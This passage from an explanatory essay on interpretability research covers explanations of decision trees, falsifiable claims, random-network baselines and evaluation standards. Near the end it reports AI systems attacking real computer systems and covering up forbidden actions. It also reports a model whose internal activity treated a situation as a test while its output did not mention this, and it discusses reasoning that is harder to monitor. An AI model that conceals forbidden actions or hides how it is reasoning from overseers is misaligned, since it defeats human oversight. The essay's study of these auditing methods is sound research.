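The first line is the bank's rule set, and the second gives the missing reasons for refusal. The rewritten model also handles missing information better. If an applicant with savings of 15,000 and no missed payments won't reveal her income, the tree can't get past its second question, but the rewritten model grants the loan.

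Rewriting also shows which trees are the same model. For the COMPAS data, McTavish and colleagues found an average of 12,785 nearly optimal trees, but only 2,135 when trees that always make the same decisions are counted as one. Many of the trees therefore differed from one another only in the order of their questions.

The shortest rewriting can still omit a valid reason. In one of McTavish and colleagues' examples, two alternatives cover every positive case, but a third combination of features would also guarantee the outcome. They offer a longer form that includes all the minimal reasons. In *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) object that rewriting a whole tree can take exponential time, and they give faster algorithms that answer the same questions directly from the tree. McTavish and colleagues expect rewriting to be quick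 for trees with few leaves, the ones people are most likely to read.

If even a minimal reason is too long, a program can look for a shorter set of conditions that makes the decision very likely instead of certain. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) studies these shorter reasons for decision trees and several other types of model.

Both sides therefore accept that people may need a program to work out the reasons for a decision from the printed tree. This weakens Rudin's claim that an interpretable model supplies its own explanation. The tree shows exactly how the bank's program reaches a decision, but it does not show an applicant which facts mattered.

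The concession is smaller than it may seem, because a computed reason differs from the imitations that Rudin criticised. The program derives the reason from the model itself, so if the program is correct, the reason holds in every possible case, not just 90% of them. With a tree, a clerk can also check the reason by hand, by confirming that no path to a different outcome fits all the stated conditions. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev still support using trees and rule lists, partly because programs can explain them exactly and quickly.

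## What else would a science of interpretability need, and does it carry over to large neural networks?

Nobody can check an explanation of a neural network with billions of parameters by hand, the way a clerk can check an explanation of a decision tree. Researchers have to infer how the network works from measurements and experiments. They can't use tests with users to confirm that their inferences are correct, because a false explanation can still convince people. Several groups have therefore proposed standards for claims about how a network works.

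### Claims that an experiment could refute

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field has relied too much on pictures and single examples that appeal to intuition. They use the bell curve to show how intuition can mislead. In one dimension, most values lie near the middle, but with 10,000 dimensions, each following a standard bell curve, nearly all points lie in a thin shell between 98 and 102 units from the centre. The internal state of a network can also have thousands of dimensions, so intuitions from everyday space may fail there too.

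Saliency maps are their main example of misplaced intuition. If a map shows which parts of a picture affected a network's output, replacing the network's parameters with random numbers should change the map. Adebayo and colleagues tried this in 2018 and found that many methods still produced nearly the same map. Some maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without using the network. People notice outlines too, so such a map looks sensible whatever the network has learned.

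Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to state claims that an experiment could refute. They show how to strengthen a claim in four steps, using neurons (a network's simple numerical units) that respond to one particular feature:

1. "Such neurons are the foundation of how networks function." No result could contradict this, because "foundation" is too vague.
2. "If responding to single features is important, we should find such neurons." This could be false, but the neurons might exist without doing anything useful.
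3. "If it is necessary for the best accuracy, switching such neurons off should lower accuracy." This predicts the result of a specific experiment.
4. "Switching off neurons that respond to curves should lower accuracy on round objects, and more so the more selective the neurons are." The rival claim is that networks rely on patterns spread across many neurons, in which case removing such a pattern should do more damage than removing single neurons.

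The third step has already been used to correct a mistaken inference. One group found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became a well-known example of a readable part of a network. When Donnelly and Roegiest later switched it off, the network detected sentiment almost as well as before.

Switching neurons off has a weakness, however, because the rest of the network learned with those neurons present. In another study, Leavitt and Morcos therefore penalised networks during training for having neurons that responded mainly to one class of image. The networks still worked with few such neurons, and some performed better.

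### The dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity significantly predicted the emotional situations. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. If you test 10,000 spots of pure noise at the usual 5% threshold, about 500 will pass by chance.

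Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. They gave BERT, a language model, random parameters, so it had learned nothing, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from a network's internal activity. The probe told positive from negative sentences better than chance.

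A likely reason is that even a random network gives each word its own arbitrary code. The average of those codes still carries information about which words were in the sentence, so the probe can learn that the code for "terrible" goes with bad reviews. Because the probe can rely on information already in the sentence, its success doesn't show that the network had learned anything about sentiment.

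Méloux and colleagues propose running the same analysis on many random copies of a network and calculating

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) ÷ (1 + number of random copies).

The test compared the trained network with 20 random copies, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/21, just under 5%, and the network could pass only by beating all 20. On 1,000 review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer passed this test. When the probes identified parts of speech instead, the middle layers passed. With so few copies, one that does well by chance can hide a real difference, so the sentiment result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. But comparing the network only with guessing would have made the evidence look much stronger than it was.

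### When several explanations fit

Méloux and colleagues call the comparison with random networks "a very low bar". Correcting for the number of tests would have been enough to dispose of the salmon result, but they think interpretability has a more basic problem, which is that several incompatible explanations often fit the same measurements. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if different values of it would always lead to different data:

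θ ≠ θ′ → P(data | θ) ≠ P(data | θ′).

If two explanations predict exactly the same data, collecting more of it can't decide between them.

This can happen when either of two causes is enough, as with the bank's applicant, whose high income or large savings alone would have got her the loan. Networks often have similar backups. Suppose two pathways, A and B, can each produce the right answer alone. Three researchers could then run sound experiments and reach different conclusions. One removes everything except A, sees that the network still works, and concludes that A is the mechanism. Another does the same with B and concludes that B is the mechanism. A third switches A off, sees no change, and concludes that A does nothing.

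Méloux and colleagues want researchers to state three things in advance: which questions an explanation should answer, what forms it may take, and how to measure its errors. The best explanation e is then the one with the lowest

average, over the chosen questions, of the error between the network's true answer and e's answer.

If we ask only whether one pathway is enough alone, the explanations "A does it" and "B does it" fit equally well. Asking what happens when each pathway is turned off rules out both, because each explanation wrongly predicts failure when the pathway it names is off. "Either is enough" correctly predicts that the network still works in both cases. Each added question requires more experiments, though, and nobody can ask every question about a large network. Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how uncertain they are about an explanation, as they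 would for a drug's effect in a clinical trial.

### What is a right answer worth?

Even when an explanation is true, a researcher can test its usefulness badly. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman argues that calls for "concrete tasks" are too vague and asks researchers to specify the possible states of the world, the actions a person can take, the information that person sees, and a rule that scores each action in each state. They also need the true statistical relationship between the information and the state.

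In Hullman's example, an auditor has to decide whether a language model's training data included toxic comments. The auditor sees a prompt, the model's reply and a description of some features inside the model, then flags the model or doesn't, and scores one point for being right. Suppose half the models in the test had toxic training data, so guessing is right 50% of the time, and an ideal reasoner using everything on the screen could be right only 55% of the time. Then no display of that information could improve on guessing by more than five percentage points. A study that found no benefit would mostly show that the task was a poor test, and the researchers could have calculated that before recruiting anyone.

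Hullman adds that changing the explanation method usually doesn't change this ceiling. A computer calculates the explanation of a loan decision from the model and the application, so an ideal reasoner who had both would learn nothing from the explanation. Real people are not ideal reasoners, and an explanation can help them use the information they already have. The argument is less convincing for the toxic-data example, because the unknown there is a fact about the model itself, and features inside the model might reveal something that one reply does not.

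Hullman's complaint about scoring applies to many studies, because researchers often tell participants one scoring rule, or none, and then analyse the results with another. Suppose a bank earns 1,000 on a repaid loan and loses 9,000 on a default, and an applicant has a 20% chance of defaulting. The expected result of lending is 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 9,000 = −1,000, so a sensible loan officer refuses. A study that scores only correct predictions of repayment would count that refusal as a mistake four times out of five.

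### Two attempts to apply such standards

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability could reveal faults that ordinary test scores miss, provided its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They imagine a program that translates "the doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires a masculine or feminine form for "doctor", and the program uses the masculine. A researcher finds a neuron that causes this choice and wants to know whether the program associates doctors with men.

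Suppose all the doctors in the training data were men and all the men were doctors. The neuron could then stand for "doctor" or "male", and testing more sentences like those in the training data wouldn't show which. Only the "doctor" reading would show bias. How the neuron responds to a female doctor or a male nurse would depend on which reading is right, so a researcher has to test sentences unlike the training data before trying to fix anything.

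Lee and colleagues rated four families of methods against their standards:

| Family of methods | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention | no | no | no |
| Probing | maybe | yes | maybe |

A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and researchers try to name them. The features depend on the text used to find them. In one case, researchers used chat conversations to find a feature for refusing requests, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that experts have named, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray, and bases its decision on those. An expert can correct a concept and see whether the decision improves. Attention methods show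 how strongly a network connects one word to another.

No family of methods met all three standards. However, the ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and they give no scoring procedure, so another group could not reproduce the table. The BERT experiment also gives reason for caution about probing's "yes" for reproducibility, because anyone could repeat a probe on a random network and get the same misleading success each time.

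*Position*, whose authors include Rudin and Semenova, turns similar demands into a checklist for papers on explanation:

- It defines precisely what it wants to explain, and for whom.
- An experiment could refute its claims.
- It tests faithfulness in a way that suits its aim, and does not offer a picture as proof.
- It names a concrete use, and does not merely say that explanations "help trust".
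- It tests the method with the intended users in the intended setting.

Hardly any papers would satisfy the first item. A language model checked 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences and found that 77% proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined a goal for their explanations. The researchers answered 25 of the same questions themselves, and their answers matched the model's 88% of the time. The percentages are therefore approximate, but the difference is too large to be explained by the model's errors.

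They also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods. About half had chosen a method partly because it was easy to implement, and 29% partly because rigorous research supported it. Although 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, about three-quarters found the methods at least moderately helpful. Enthusiasts may have been more likely to answer the survey, and people who can't check an explanation can't easily judge whether it helped.

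### Does interpretability depend on people?

Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability by what a human can understand, which suggests that only experiments with people can establish it. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, instead derive it from premises, as a mathematician derives geometry from axioms. They start by describing a type of user, who has a fixed vocabulary and limited time to reason. A model is interpretable for that user if it satisfies three premises:

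- The model and the user mean the same thing by each concept. If the bank's model has a score for "income", the score must rise whenever the user would say that income has risen.
- The output depends only on those concepts. Two applicants with the same missed payments, income and savings must get the same decision, whatever their postcodes.
- The model combines concepts only in ways the user can follow. A rule with a thousand conditions fails, even if each condition is clear.

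They express these premises as symmetries, which are changes that leave something else unchanged. The second premise, for instance, requires that for every input z and every change g that leaves the concepts alone,

f(g(z)) = f(z),

where f is the model. A program can measure how far a model violates this, or a designer can build the model so that it cannot. A bank that builds its model this way can guarantee that postcode has no influence of its own on any applicant, including applicants unlike those in its data. No experiment with loan officers could establish that.

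But such a proof doesn't show whether the premises are true of the bank's staff. Loan officers may mean different things by "reliable payer", and only testing them would show whether they do. The third premise requires a limit on how much people can follow, which has to come from experiments like the one with the aliens. The second premise treats the bank's list, set, tree and score as the same model, although format affected how well people remembered equivalent models in the checkpoint experiment.

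The two positions are closer than they appear. Barbiero and colleagues call interpretability "inherently subjective", citing Doshi-Velez and Kim, and compare a change of user to a change in Euclid's postulates, which produces a different but consistent geometry. The two sides disagree about where to start. Once someone has described the user, a formal theory can rule out a whole class of faults, but its relevance to real users would be limited by the accuracy of that description.

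### Networks too large to replace with rules

Rudin's advice to build a readable model instead is hard to follow for large language models. *Position* still prefers readable models where feasible, but concedes that many modern models, including language models, have no known readable equivalent, so post hoc methods are often the only tools available. Barbiero and colleagues are more optimistic. They built language models that satisfy their symmetries and perform as well as equivalent opaque ones, and conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". Building new models doesn't help anyone who has to investigate an opaque one already in use, but their theory also offers ways to make existing models more interpretable.

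Mechanistic interpretability looks inside a trained network for the parts that do particular jobs and studies how those parts work together. Its most ambitious aim was to reverse-engineer a whole network into an algorithm that people could understand.

Two of the leading groups have moved away from that aim. Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. They wanted to measure progress with proxy tasks, which can be tested on today's models and stand in for a later safety problem. Doubt about the original goal also played a part. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

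Anthropic's team followed a year later, mainly because it saw urgent uses for what it could already do. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim to fully understand the mechanisms of networks, and now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that people monitor language models partly by reading the reasoning they write out before answering, and this reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators need to find out what caused this behaviour.

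This new direction is much like application-grounded evaluation, because in both, researchers judge a method by whether it helps with a real job. DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as asking the model or reading its written reasoning, and designing new ones only when those fail. This advice largely answers Krishnan's objection that people can often pursue the aims of interpretability without it.

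There are also differences, as a recent method from Anthropic illustrates. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. A better reconstruction implies that the description carried more information. Auditors used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

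That audit was real work done by the people responsible for it, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present the findings as case studies. They confirmed the findings with independent methods but did not compare auditors who had the descriptions with auditors who didn't. They did make such a comparison on a benchmark, where investigators had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Investigators with the new method did better than those without it, but all the investigators were AI agents, and researchers had planted the fault. Doshi-Velez and Kim's highest level of evidence requires a single study with both the audit's realism and the benchmark's comparison.

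As with the simpler tests with volunteers, success on a proxy task might not predict success on the real one. A method that finds planted faults might miss faults that arise by accident in training, especially if a future model is much more capable than the ones tested.

### The case for basic research

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical reply to the DeepMind team, argues that proxy tasks favour whatever beats simple baselines, whether or not it helps anyone understand the network. Its example is Anthropic's verbal descriptions. Nobody can trace which part of the internal activity led to a given phrase, and the describing model may describe thoughts that the other model never had. This is a fair worry, because training does not directly reward faithful descriptions. Confirming each finding by other means, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did, reduces the risk but makes the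 method less convenient.

A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues more broadly that it is almost impossible to say beforehand how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. The reader gives the example of Newton or Darwin having to predict the effects of their theories before inventing them. This is a good reason not to demand a plan for every project, but it helps little in choosing projects, because people forget the curious researchers whose work, unlike Newton's and Darwin's, led nowhere.

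The argument from incompleteness gives a more specific reason, because a proxy task tests only for problems somebody has already thought of. An open-ended study of what networks learn might find others, as the pneumonia researchers came across the asthma rule.

Both laboratories still do some research of this kind. Anthropic's team continues to study the basic science of how models reason and generalise. DeepMind's team allows projects that start from curiosity, but recommends a time limit and a proxy task at the end to check the result. *Position* mainly criticises methods that claim to help users, and largely exempts research on the inside of networks that seeks only scientific understanding. Exempting this research from tests with users seems right, since a discovery about how a network stores grammar can be valuable before anyone has a use for it. But the research still needs the comparison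 with a random network, because the researchers can still mistake noise for a discovery.
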